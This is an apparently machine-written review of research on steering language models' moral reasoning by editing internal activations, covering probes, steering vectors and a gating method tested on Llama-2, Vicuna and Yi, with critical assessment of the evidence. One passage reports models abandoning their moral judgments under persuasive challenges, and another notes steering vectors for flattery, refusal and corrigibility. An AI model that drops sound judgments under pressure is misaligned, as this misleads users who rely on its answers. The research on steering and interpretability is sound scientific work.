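# Steering the moral reasoning of language models by calibrated edits to their internal representations

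## What it means to steer a model's moral reasoning from the inside

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text it reads or writes. Steering its moral reasoning from the inside means changing some of these numbers while it answers a moral question, without rewording the question or retraining the model. The change makes the answer lean toward one ethical framework, a general theory of what makes acts right or wrong. Most of the research deals with two frameworks: utilitarianism, which judges an act by its consequences for welfare, and deontology, which judges it by duties and rules. The most developed method, from *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026), edits only selected components of the model and lets the user set a numerical balance between the two frameworks.

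Suppose a teacher suspects that a student cheated on an exam. She can raise it with the student and follow the school's policy on dishonesty, or she can falsify evidence to ensure the student is punished. A utilitarian would tell her to talk to the student, because false evidence could ruin an innocent person and, if discovered, would destroy trust in the school. Those harms outweigh the benefit of a quick conviction. A deontologist would give the same advice for different reasons: falsifying evidence is lying, the teacher could not want everyone in her position to do it, and it treats the student merely as a means to keeping up standards.

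Xu and Sun (2026) gave the case to OLMo-3-7B, a small model with public weights, in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. Under a neutral instruction, the model chose the honest course and gave both kinds of reason, citing harm to an innocent student as well as fairness and due process. When they told it to reason from Kant's ethics, the best-known form of deontology, it chose the same course but cited only honesty, universal rules and respect for persons. A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each framework. The neutral answer got 0.83 on both, while the Kantian answer got 1.00 for Kantian deontology and 0.00 for utilitarianism. The decision does change in other cases, and Xu and Sun note that the two frameworks conflict when a lie would save a life.

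An edit might alter at least four things: the framework a response names, the reasons it gives, its verdict, and what an agent then does. These can easily be inconsistent with each other. A response can name a utilitarian perspective but argue from promises and rights, and an agent can write a scrupulous answer and then act differently.

The studies differ in what they score. Yuan and colleagues use a fixed prompt that asks for a verdict and then one sentence beginning "From a [framework] perspective". They measure which framework's name fills the blank, and they state that the internal decision points they look for concern the perspective, not the verdict. Xu and Sun's grader gives no credit for naming a framework or agreeing with its verdict, only for applying its standard to the situation in a way that supports the conclusion. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity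 of LLM Moral Judgment*, score only the verdict, as the share of 60 samples per scenario in which a model picks the rule-breaking action. None of the three studies lets a model act on its answer, although Yuan and colleagues give the move from chatbots to agents as one reason for their work.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, an early model that comes up again below, that vector has 1,600 entries. It starts out as an embedding, a vector the model has learned for the token, and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the step for layer l as

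h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the residual stream at one position, a is what the layer's attention heads contribute and f is what its feed-forward network contributes.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer has many heads running in parallel (32 in Llama-2-7B), and each one assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and combines information from them according to those weights. This is how "falsify evidence", early in the teacher's dilemma, can affect the word the model writes at the end. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by a matrix, the attention output projection, to produce a single vector with the same dimension as the residual stream.

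The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. In the models that Yuan and colleagues edit, it takes the stream vector x and computes a much longer intermediate vector

m = φ(x·W_gate) ⊙ (x·W_up)

where φ is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A third matrix, W_down, shrinks m back to the width of the stream. Each entry of m is a feed-forward unit, and an edit can overwrite some units and leave their neighbours alone.

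After the last layer, the model uses a different matrix that is also called the output projection. It has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final stream vector by each column to get a score for that token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Each column is therefore a direction in the same space as the stream, so researchers can measure how closely an internal component lines up with, for example, the column for the first token of "deontology".

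Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so an experimenter can subtract one attention head's contribution without editing the rest. Anything she adds at one layer stays in the sum, where later layers can read it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

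### Probes and steering vectors

A probe tests whether some property is readable from the activations. Yuan and colleagues probe single attention heads. They run the model on thousands of labelled moral questions and record each head's output x at the final token. For each head they then fit weights w that predict the label y, by making

Σ (y − x·w)² + λ‖w‖²

as small as possible. The first term punishes wrong predictions and the second, whose strength is λ, punishes large weights, so that the probe does not simply memorise its examples. They fit on half of the data, predict the other half, swap the halves, and rank heads by how well the predicted order of the labels matches the true order. A high rank shows that the information is there. It does not show that the model uses it when it answers, a caution that Xu and Sun repeat from earlier work on probing.

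A steering vector is a way to intervene. The experimenter runs the model on two contrasting prompts, records the activations at the same layer and position in both runs, and subtracts one from the other. Averaging over many such pairs washes out the accidents of particular wordings. Xu and Sun, for example, pose each situation once with a neutral request for a decision and its reasons, and once with an instruction that names and defines a framework. They average the differences at layer 20 of 32 and scale the result to length one. During generation they replace the stream vector h at that layer with

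h + αv

at the last position of the prompt and at every position the model writes after it. Here v is the steering vector and the coefficient α sets the dose. A negative α pushes the other way. The vector contains whatever differed between the two prompts, including differences nobody intended, and the control experiments on moral steering turn on exactly this.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built vectors from a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the model's residual stream as the model continued a new text. With this vector added, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. In GPT-2-XL, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of continuations that mentioned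 weddings from about 2% to over 90%. Earlier methods had searched for such vectors by optimisation. Turner and colleagues needed only subtraction to compute theirs, but they still had to find the layer and the coefficient by trial and error.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, pointed out that using a single pair of prompts did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, so they averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. (Later papers cite this one under Rimsky, another name for the same first author.) Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question, ending once with the letter of the answer that showed a behaviour and once with the letter of the answer that showed its opposite, so the two texts differed by one token. They did this for seven behaviours, including flattery of the user and refusal. The models are now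 outdated, but Xu and Sun's 2026 experiments use the same addition.

### Localized and calibrated edits

The coefficient α is hard to set because it can be any number, and nobody knows in advance what a given value will do. Turner and colleagues report that their coefficients were typically below 15. Panickssery and colleagues found that both GPT-4 and human readers judged the text to be worse when multipliers were large, and they restricted the range by hand. Yuan and colleagues' main complaint is that the user knows neither the smallest α that has an effect nor the largest that can be used before side effects begin.

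This is partly because adding αv shifts every prompt by the same amount, wherever it starts. If v has length one, v·h measures how far the stream h already points along v, and the addition raises that value by exactly α. With α = 3, a prompt that starts at −1 ends at 2, and one that starts at 2 ends at 5. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises contrastive activation addition because the method does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present, so the coefficient does not fully determine the result.

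Yuan and colleagues ask for two properties. An edit is localized if it changes only selected components, which in their case are those where the two moral frameworks compete for influence. It is calibrated if the user states a bounded preference and gets a predictable output. The user gives each framework a weight between 0 and 1, with the two weights summing to 1. A scorer reads the response and returns two shares on the same scale. The aim is to minimize the average distance between the requested and measured shares, so that a request for 0.7 utilitarian produces a response scored at 0.7. Calibration in this sense depends on the scorer as much as on the model. If the scorer counts names, the user has calibrated only how often those names appear in the response.

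α alone provides neither property. It sets how strong the push is but not where it ends, and a vector added to the whole stream reaches every later head and feed-forward unit. Localizing an edit does not calibrate it. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early localized edit, ranked attention heads by how well probes could read truthfulness from them and shifted only the top ones, but the strength of the shift was still an open-ended α. Yuan and colleagues' method, Convergent-Divergent Routing, edits only the layers where both frameworks rely on the same heads but on different feed-forward units.

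### Editing compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An obvious alternative to editing a model's activations is to prompt it. As a baseline, Yuan and colleagues use a prompt that assigns each moral framework a percentage and tells the model to favour the framework with the higher percentage in close cases. A prompt takes little effort to write and anyone can read it, but the model may not treat "70%" as a quantity. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the moral leaning persists for every later user until someone trains it out or loads another copy. An edit to the activations lasts for one response and leaves the weights unchanged, but it requires access to the model's internals, so the moral-steering experiments here use models with public weights.

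*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the usual advantages of steering vectors: they tend to need less data than fine-tuning, take little computation to apply, and can be combined with prompts. Panickssery and colleagues tested the combination in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. With no intervention, the average probability of the answer showing corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) was 0.57. A system prompt asking for the behaviour raised it to 0.79, the vector alone to 0.83, and the two together to 0.93. The vector had no useful effect on flattery, for which the average probability fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. The saving in computation was modest at that scale, with the vector taking under five minutes on one graphics processor and fine-tuning taking ten minutes on two.

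### The case for a model with a setting

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make the general case for setting a model's ethics in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They call a model steerably pluralistic if, given a question and an attribute such as a value, a culture or a school of philosophy, it produces a response that is consistent with that attribute or follows from it. They argue that a model that cannot take up other outlooks poorly serves people who do not share its own, and that many models already lean toward the views of wealthy, liberal Americans. They distinguish a steerable model from one that lays out every reasonable answer and from one whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population.

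They also observe that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a hard dilemma on which a population would disagree. A single answer is convenient to test for, but it may also be the rival's answer, as in the teacher's case, and then only the model's reasons can show whether it took up the perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) likewise takes steerable pluralism to mean adopting a policy rather than copying its outputs. It reports one domain in which models had similar output accuracy but very different scores for their decision process.

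Most proposed uses are in social simulation, where a researcher wants artificial participants who reason as people with a given outlook would, or in personal assistance, where a user wants advice that starts from her own values. Sauter and Schirmer add that a legal system might need a strictly rule-based stance, while a personal assistant might need more sensitivity to relationships and emotions. Sorensen and colleagues concede that someone has to decide which attributes are acceptable, and that broad labels can oversimplify the people they describe. None of these uses strictly requires internal edits if a prompt can reliably do the same job, so the case for editing depends on prompts failing to do so.

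### The datasets

Seven collections of moral material recur in the experiments.

- ETHICS has five classification tasks, each tied to a moral theory or concept; its deontology questions, as Yuan and colleagues use them, ask whether an action is acceptable, and its utilitarianism questions ask which of two situations is more pleasant.
- AITA gathers everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong.
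- DailyDilemmas contains 1,360 dilemmas from daily life.
- MoralChoice offers scenarios with two possible actions, in a low-ambiguity and a high-ambiguity set; the latter has 680 dilemmas built around the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, such as "Do not kill".
- MoReBench pairs dilemmas by expert writers with rubrics for grading the reasoning, and supplies the framework definitions that Xu and Sun put into their instructions.
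- Social Chemistry 101 collects the social and moral norms that people apply to ordinary situations.
- NormBank collects social norms too, but ties each one to a particular setting and to the roles of the people in it.

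## Probing studies: where moral distinctions can be read in the activations

Strengthening one ethical framework in a model without changing another assumes that the model represents them separately. The model might instead place every moral question on a single scale from acceptable to unacceptable, in which case a "deontology" edit would only make it more or less approving. Probes can test this assumption without editing the model.

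### One moral scale or several

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (a separate paper from Xu and Sun's), trained probes on the five tasks of the ETHICS dataset: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. They used six models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Each probe is a logistic regression,

P(y = 1) = σ(w·h + b)

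where h is the stream vector at the last token, w and b are what the probe learns, and σ squashes the result into a probability. They trained a separate probe for every task at every layer. None of the prompts named a framework, so the probes could not simply detect the word "utilitarian".

Within a single task, the probes reached 95% accuracy for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism in Llama-3.3-70B. They mostly scored between 80% and 90% even in Gemma-3-4B, which had no instruction tuning, so whatever they detect is already present after pretraining.

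A more informative test is to train a probe on one task and score it on another without retraining. Xu and colleagues found that some probes transferred much better than others. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe got 67% of virtue questions right, while the commonsense probe got 51% of justice questions right, where guessing would give 50%. This is evidence against the model having only one moral scale, because every probe should then find that scale and transfer about equally well. These measurements were taken about 65% of the way through the network, where transfer peaked in every model. The probes also gave high confidence scores when they failed, and on some transfers the average gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 0.4.

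Xu and colleagues conclude that this rules out a single scale, but I don't think their evidence is enough to show that, because the five tasks use different kinds of questions.

The virtue prompt asks whether a behaviour reflects a trait. The right answer is yes both for a kind act paired with "kind" and for a rude act paired with "rude", so a probe for acceptability should struggle there regardless of how the model stores morality. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology and utilitarianism probes showed no conflict on nearly half of the test scenarios. Xu and colleagues suggest that the two may have partly merged in that model into a simple distinction between acceptable and unacceptable.

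Other probing studies disagree on the same question. Li, Teng and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, argue that models compress distinct moral concepts together. They tested this on 23 models with 251,000 moral vectors based on Social Chemistry 101. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, describe moral concepts inside models as distributed, layered and partly disentangled. However, they studied moral foundations, which are broad concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, and a model could separate those without separating Kant's ethics from Bentham's.

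### Templates and answer letters

After submitting their paper, Xu and colleagues ran checks that weaken its main claims. They reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning and found a low correlation between each probe's predictions before and after. They infer that the probes partly depend on the wording of the ETHICS templates, which differs from task to task.

They maintain that the transfer results hold despite this, because probes that relied on generic surface cues would transfer uniformly. That is true of cues common to all five tasks, but cues specific to one task's template would produce the uneven transfer they observed. The rewording test suggests that the probes use such template-specific cues.

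They also added the probe directions to the activations as steering vectors. This changed how often the model picked answer A over answer B, but it did not make the model's ethical judgments more accurate. The format of the utilitarianism task may explain this. Each question presents two situations, A and B, in random order, and the label records whether A is the more pleasant one, so the label gives the letter of the correct answer. If the model usually answers correctly, a probe can score well by detecting which letter the model is about to write, without detecting anything about utility. Steering along that probe's direction will then change which letter the model writes.

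### When the probes disagree

Xu and colleagues also asked whether a model answers less consistently when its deontology and utilitarianism probes disagree. They defined a conflict score

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

where p_d and p_u are the two probes' probabilities for the same scenario, and c = 2|p − 0.5| measures how far each is from a coin toss. With p_d = 0.9 and p_u = 0.2, the disagreement is 0.7 and the lower confidence is 0.6, so C = 0.42. With p_u = 0.45, the disagreement is still 0.45, but the utilitarianism probe is nearly undecided and C drops to 0.045.

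They took scenarios with high and low scores, sampled ten answers to each at a high-randomness setting, and computed the entropy of the choices, which is 0 if all ten agree and 1 if they split evenly. Entropy rose with conflict in all three models for which they report the correlation (r = 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B). Conflict therefore accounts for roughly 8 to 13% of the variation in entropy (r²).

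A difficult scenario may make the probes disagree and also make the model's answer less certain, without either effect causing the other. Xu and colleagues did not control for difficulty, but they name the measures that a proper control would need, such as how improbable the text is under the model and how narrowly the model favors one answer over the other.

The score may also count some prediction errors as conflict. Every scenario comes from one task, so at least one of the two probes is working outside the task it was trained on. In the transfer tests, probes used this way were confident and often wrong.

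### Frameworks across the steps of an answer

A single answer can draw on several moral frameworks in turn. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to reason in four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. The scenarios came from ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories, whose short narratives each pair a moral action with an immoral one. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points among five frameworks for each step. The frameworks were deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement: contractualism, which asks what principles nobody could reasonably reject, and contractarianism, which asks what self-interested bargainers would accept.

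The framework with the most points counts as dominant, and a switch is a change of dominant framework between consecutive steps. For example, an answer whose steps run deontology, virtue, utilitarianism, utilitarianism has two switches in three transitions, a rate of 67%. Over 3,596 answers, the average switch rate ranged from 55.4% to 57.7% across models. Only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers kept the same dominant framework throughout.

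These switches are often small, because the dominant framework typically gets about 35 of the 100 points and a slight shift in emphasis can put another framework ahead. All three models also leaned toward utilitarianism at the third step, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase "multiple perspectives" may itself lead models to weigh costs and benefits.

Human annotators broadly agreed with the scoring model on which frameworks a step used, but the two differed widely on whether switching between frameworks was reasonable. The annotators judged 94.4% of the switches they reviewed to be logically justified. The scoring model's measure of justified switching averaged only about 0.19 out of 1, and nearly all of that came from answers with no switches, which automatically score 1.

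Models were less accurate when they had to stay within one moral framework. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios, accuracy against the benchmark labels was 60.8% when the models reasoned in steps and chose their frameworks freely, but 53.4% when they had to use a single framework, about the same as without any steps. A user who steers a model toward one framework may therefore get worse answers by the usual benchmarks, although those benchmarks were not designed to measure fidelity to a theory.

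Steadier answers held up better under pressure. Huang and colleagues took 20 answers that kept to one framework and 20 that drifted, and challenged each with three persuasive attacks. The models' self-reports showed a changed judgment in 88.3% of the challenges to drifting answers and 68.3% of the challenges to steady ones. The significance test treats the 120 challenges as independent, but they come from only 40 answers, so the difference is less certain than the p-value of 0.015 suggests.

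For the two models with public weights, they then trained linear probes to predict the five-way split of points from the stream vector at the end of each step. The best layer was 63 of 81 in Llama and 17 of 81 in Qwen. At those layers, the probes' predictions diverged from the real split by 22.2% less in Llama and 16.8% less in Qwen than those of a baseline that used only the step.

Probe error was lowest at layer 63 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen, but many other layers did almost as well, so neither should be treated as the place where the model represents ethics. In Llama, 26 of the 81 layers came within 0.005 of the best error, and layer 50 nearly matched layer 63 (0.1241 against 0.1234). Qwen had 14 such layers, and its probes failed to train properly at 23 late layers, which the authors exclude. The probe also reads the activations just after the model has written the step whose wording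 determined the score, so some of what it detects may be a record of words like "duty" and "harm" rather than anything that led the model to write them.

### Dedicated circuits or general representations

A model might have circuits that specialise in moral reasoning, or it might answer moral questions with the representations it uses for everything else. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of either in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, an observational study of one small model. Of the 54 prompts they gave it, 31 were versions of the trolley problem, in which one person can die to save five. Fifteen of these varied how the trolley is diverted, and 16 varied who the people are. The remaining prompts were other dilemmas, policy questions, questions about ethics itself and role-playing scenarios.

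The researchers used a dashboard from the research group Transluce that lists the feed-forward units with unusually extreme activations and automatically describes what each responds to. They labelled a unit as ethical if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "duty" or "harm", then removed 88 units whose descriptions used the word in an irrelevant sense.

In every group of prompts, about 5% of the listed units got the ethics label. These units ranked higher on the trolley prompts, where the first one typically came third in the list, compared with ninth for the other groups. Ethics labels were also about four times as common in the top ten for the trolley prompts as in the list as a whole. Much of this depends on one unit, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people, and which was in the top ten for all 31 trolley prompts. Without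 its label, ethics labels are about twice as common in the top ten as in the whole list.

Many of the other prominent descriptions matched the prompt's setting, such as railways for a trolley prompt and the military for a prompt about a military order. Changing the method of diverting the trolley reordered the top eight units more than changing the people did. Moral vocabulary in the prompt was not enough to bring ethics units to the top. When the prompt asked the model to rank five moral foundations, the highest-ranked ethics unit was 78th.

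Dasdan and colleagues suggest that the setting may select a family of representations, within which the model then works out its answer. They call this hypothesis frame-conditioned moral computation. Simple word matching would explain much of the same pattern, since a prompt containing "lever" will activate units that respond to levers.

The results do not show whether moral reasoning has dedicated circuits. The study tested no non-moral prompts for comparison, so nobody can say whether 5% is high or low. The ethics units were spread across the layers about as widely as expected by chance, which gives no sign of a moral region, but a unit described as medical may still be essential to a judgment about a medical dilemma. The scores also combine activity from the prompt with activity from the model's answer. Dasdan and colleagues did not edit any units, so they do not know which ones affected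 the verdicts.

### Why a readable property may go unused

A toy model makes the problem concrete. Suppose its stream has two entries at the last token. The first is 1 if the scenario involves a lie and −1 if it does not, and the second is 1 if someone gets hurt and −1 if nobody does. The model answers "wrong" when h·u is positive, with u = (0, 1). A probe with weights w = (1, 0) detects lies perfectly, but the answer depends only on harm. Adding the probe's direction to the stream gives

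(h + αw)·u = h·u + α(w·u) = h·u

because w·u = 0. No value of α changes the answer.

If most lies in the dataset hurt someone, the lie probe will also predict the model's answers quite well. A correlation between a probe and behaviour, like the one Xu and colleagues found for conflict, therefore cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Their steering test is better evidence because they changed the activations and measured the effect. But it shows only that steering along these particular directions did not improve moral judgment. The model could be using the same information along another direction.

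Activation patching is a more direct check. The experimenter copies activations from one run into another and sees whether the answer changes. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) combines patching with probes to separate what the network represents from what affects its output. It tests the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B on 100 moral dilemmas, each in three framings.

The best layer for a probe may not be the best layer for an edit. Suppose that layer 12 of a 30-layer model turns information about lying into a higher score for "wrong", and that layer 20 adds a strong second copy of the information that no later layer uses. A probe will work best after layer 20, but changing the answer requires an edit before layer 12, because an edit to the second copy has no effect.

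Huang and colleagues report a mismatch of this kind, but their two steering tests measure different things, and only one involved generating text. Both tests used a vector equal to the average activations of steady answers minus those of drifting answers, so they targeted consistency.

The layer sweep added the vector to stored activations at 14 layers per model, with α = 0.3, and used each layer's probe to predict the frameworks again. The estimated switching rate fell most at layer 6 in Llama (by 6.7%) and layer 1 in Qwen (by 8.9%), far from the best probe layers. But the models never ran on the altered activations, so no later layer could respond to them. The sweep also used the same vector, computed at the best probe layer, at every layer. The paper describes these figures as an upper bound and makes no causal claim from them. They show how easily one vector changes the probes' predictions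 at different depths, but not where an edit would change a model's answer.

The generation-time test compared the accuracy of steady and drifting answers written with the vector added at layer 63 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen. The advantage of steady answers grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen at α = 5 and fell from 1.3 to −0.2 points in Llama at α = 10. Only the steered models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits, so the compression could account for some or all of either change. Because the two models changed in opposite directions and neither had a matching baseline, the test gives little reason to expect that steering at the best probe layer will have a predictable effect.

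### What probes can say about location

Probing can show that a distinction is linearly readable by a certain depth, and it can compare depths on the same data, which helps narrow a search. It cannot show which layer produced the distinction, because information written at layer 10 may still be readable at layer 60. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that a linear probe misses.

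Yuan and colleagues' head probes avoid this carry-over because a head's output contains only what that head adds. A high-ranking head is only a candidate until changing or blocking its output is shown to change the model's answer.

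## Locating and gating the points where two ethical frameworks part

Yuan and colleagues use probing to identify candidate attention heads. Convergent-Divergent Routing, which they presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026, also identifies feed-forward units for each framework. It then blocks the signal from certain heads to certain units while the model generates its answer, so any change in the answer must come from the block.

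Utilitarianism and deontology often give opposite advice in idealized cases such as the trolley problem. Yuan and colleagues take this as a hint that a model contains internal points where it can be nudged toward one or the other. They picture two pathways that run through the same attention heads and then split into different feed-forward units. But two theories can conflict without a model having such points, so the evidence has to come from searching for them and testing the effects of editing them.

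### Heads that predict the answers to both tasks

Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. For each of these 1,024 heads, Yuan and colleagues train one ridge probe on 18,200 deontology questions from ETHICS and another on 13,700 utilitarianism questions. They score each probe by Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and true labels, where 0 means no relation.

A head counts as relevant to a framework if this correlation exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off is 0.40 for both frameworks in Llama and 0.57 for both in Yi-1.5-6B-Chat. In Vicuna-7B-v1.5 it is 0.43 for utilitarianism and 0.53 for deontology. If half the labels are positive and half negative, a correlation of 0.40 means the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one about 73% of the time. At 0.57 the figure is about 83%.

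The heads that pass both tests are called shared heads. Their outputs predict the right answers to both ETHICS tasks, judging whether an action is acceptable and picking the more pleasant of two situations. No probe was trained to predict which framework the model would reason from, so despite the name, the tests do not show that two moral pathways meet at these heads.

Such heads might serve any kind of evaluation. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, searched 14 open-weight models for heads that change a moral answer. They ran each model on pairs of nearly identical phrases, such as comforting and mocking a crying child, and copied one head's output at a time from one run into the other. The ten heads they kept in each model accounted for about the same share of the effect on questions of etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence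 as on moral questions (a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally", and 0.90 when it did not). Many of the shared heads may well be general judgment heads too, although Liga and colleagues used different models from Yuan and colleagues, and a head that has a causal effect is not necessarily one that a probe ranks highly.

### Units that respond to a framework's name

Yuan and colleagues use no labelled examples to choose the feed-forward units. They take v, the column of the model's final output projection for the first token of "deontology" or "utilitarianism". For each unit r they take w_r, the unit's column in the matrix W_up, and compute

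s_r = w_r · v

The unit's activation depends partly on x·w_r, where x is the vector that the feed-forward network reads. If s_r is large, x·w_r rises as x moves toward the framework's name. In each layer they keep the units with

s_r ≥ μ + γσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that layer. They set γ to 0.5 for both frameworks in Llama and 0.9 for both in Yi. In Vicuna they use 0.3 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology.

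This score has weaknesses. It measures what a unit reads, but W_down determines what the unit writes back to the stream, so a unit that responds to "deontology" could push the model toward something else. Tokenizers also tend to split long, rare words, so the first token of "deontology" may be a fragment that begins many unrelated words.

The cut-off also fixes in advance roughly how many units qualify. In a bell-shaped distribution, 30.9% of values lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean. In an average layer of Llama, the method selects 30.6% of the units for utilitarianism and 30.3% for deontology. The same calculation gives 38.2% for Vicuna's utilitarian units, where the method selects 38.0%, and 18.4% for Yi, where it selects 18.2% and 18.1%. These counts therefore don't measure how much of a layer deals with ethics, since the same rule would presumably select about 30%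 of Llama's units for an unrelated concept.

### Branch points and gating

A layer is a branch point if it has at least one shared head and its two sets of units, C_U and C_D, overlap by less than a threshold τ. Yuan and colleagues measure the overlap with the Jaccard index,

J = |C_U ∩ C_D| / |C_U ∪ C_D|

which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical.

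To produce utilitarian reasoning, the method computes c, the combined contribution of the layer's shared heads to the residual stream, at each branch point and subtracts it to get x̃ = x − c. It then computes the feed-forward activations twice, once from x and once from x̃. Units that belong only to deontology take their values from x̃, as if the shared heads had contributed nothing, and all other units take theirs from x. W_down then turns the combined activations into the layer's output. For deontological reasoning, the method does the same to the units that belong only to utilitarianism.

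In a toy layer whose stream has two entries, the output column is (1, 0) for "deontology" and (0, 1) for "utilitarianism". The layer's three heads have rank correlations of 0.55, 0.48 and 0.20 for deontology and 0.50, 0.15 and 0.45 for utilitarianism. With a cut-off of 0.40, only head 1 meets the cut-off for both frameworks.

The layer also has four units. For simplicity, suppose the factor φ(x·W_gate) is 1 for all of them, so each activation is x·w_r. Let x = (3, 2). Head 1 contributed c = (2, 1) of this, so x̃ = (1, 1).

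| Unit | w_r | Deontology score | Utilitarianism score | Unedited activation | Utilitarian setting | Deontological setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns of scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so with γ = 0.5 a unit needs a score of at least 1.5. Units 1 and 3 qualify for deontology, and units 2 and 3 for utilitarianism. One unit out of three is in both sets, so J = 1/3. The utilitarian setting changes only unit 1, whose activation falls from 6 to 2. The activation stays above 0 because the unit still receives what the other heads and the earlier layers add to the stream.

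Unlike adding a steering vector, gating has no coefficient to tune. The size and direction of the change depend on what the shared heads contributed. Gating removes their influence on a unit, so if that influence lowered the unit's activation, gating raises it. If head 1 had contributed (−2, 1) to the same stream, x̃ would be (5, 1), and silencing the head would raise unit 1 from 6 to 10.

The block also applies only within a single layer. The shared heads' output stays in the residual stream, where later layers can read it, although Yuan and colleagues describe gating as blocking downstream propagation. At the next branch point, the method subtracts only what that layer's own shared heads added, so a deontological unit in layer 14 can still respond to what a shared head wrote in layer 13.

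### Two ways to score the result

The test set consists of 495 everyday dilemmas from AITA, summarized by GPT-4o mini. The model must give a one-sentence reason that begins "From a [framework] perspective", and it chooses which framework to name. Yuan and colleagues measure the model's leaning in two ways.

One is a count of names. A response is utilitarian if it mentions only utilitarianism and deontological if it mentions only deontology, and the utilitarian share is

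U_ip = (utilitarian responses) / (responses that follow the instructions)

They discard responses that don't open with the required phrase or that analyse both frameworks. A response that weighs duties against consequences is therefore excluded rather than counted as evenly balanced.

The other measure uses the model's probabilities for the token that follows "From a". If p_uti and p_deo are the probabilities of the first tokens of "utilitarianism" and "deontology", then

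U_op = p_uti / (p_uti + p_deo)

and the reported figure is the average over all dilemmas. With p_uti = 0.6 and p_deo = 0.2, U_op is 0.75. It is also 0.75 with 0.06 and 0.02, although the model would then probably continue with some other word. The advantage of this measure is that it is continuous. It can register a shift from 0.55 to 0.75 in a single response, whereas the count would typically show the same name both times.

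Both measures and the choice of units depend on the framework's name. The output column used to choose which units to gate belongs to the same token whose probability U_op tracks. The edit could therefore succeed by making one word less likely after "From a", so that the model names a different framework without changing its reasoning.

### What gating did to three models

The table gives the average of U_op in percent, with the share of responses naming utilitarianism (U_ip) in brackets.

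| Model | Unedited | Utilitarian setting | Deontological setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62.5 (60.9) | 83.5 (84.4) | 19.6 (17.8) |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 80.9 (81.9) | 61.0 (60.1) | 15.5 (14.0) |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58.1 (59.4) | 89.1 (90.7) | 15.8 (14.4) |

All three models named utilitarianism more often than deontology before any edit. In Llama and Yi, both settings produced large shifts in the intended direction. Discarded responses don't explain these shifts. Yi had the most, at 15.2% in the utilitarian setting and 11.3% in the deontological one. Even if all of these had named the unintended framework, Yi's utilitarian share would have been about 77% and 24% respectively, still well above and well below its share before editing.

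In Vicuna, the utilitarian setting lowered the utilitarian share from 80.9% to 61.0%. Yuan and colleagues call this a milder response and conclude that gating reliably moves behaviour toward the target framework in all three models. That is wrong for Vicuna, where both edits made the model more deontological. The 20-point fall is too large to be sampling error, which is about two percentage points for a share of this size with 495 dilemmas. Comparing the two settings only with each other would hide the problem, because the utilitarian share is still 46 points higher under the utilitarian setting.

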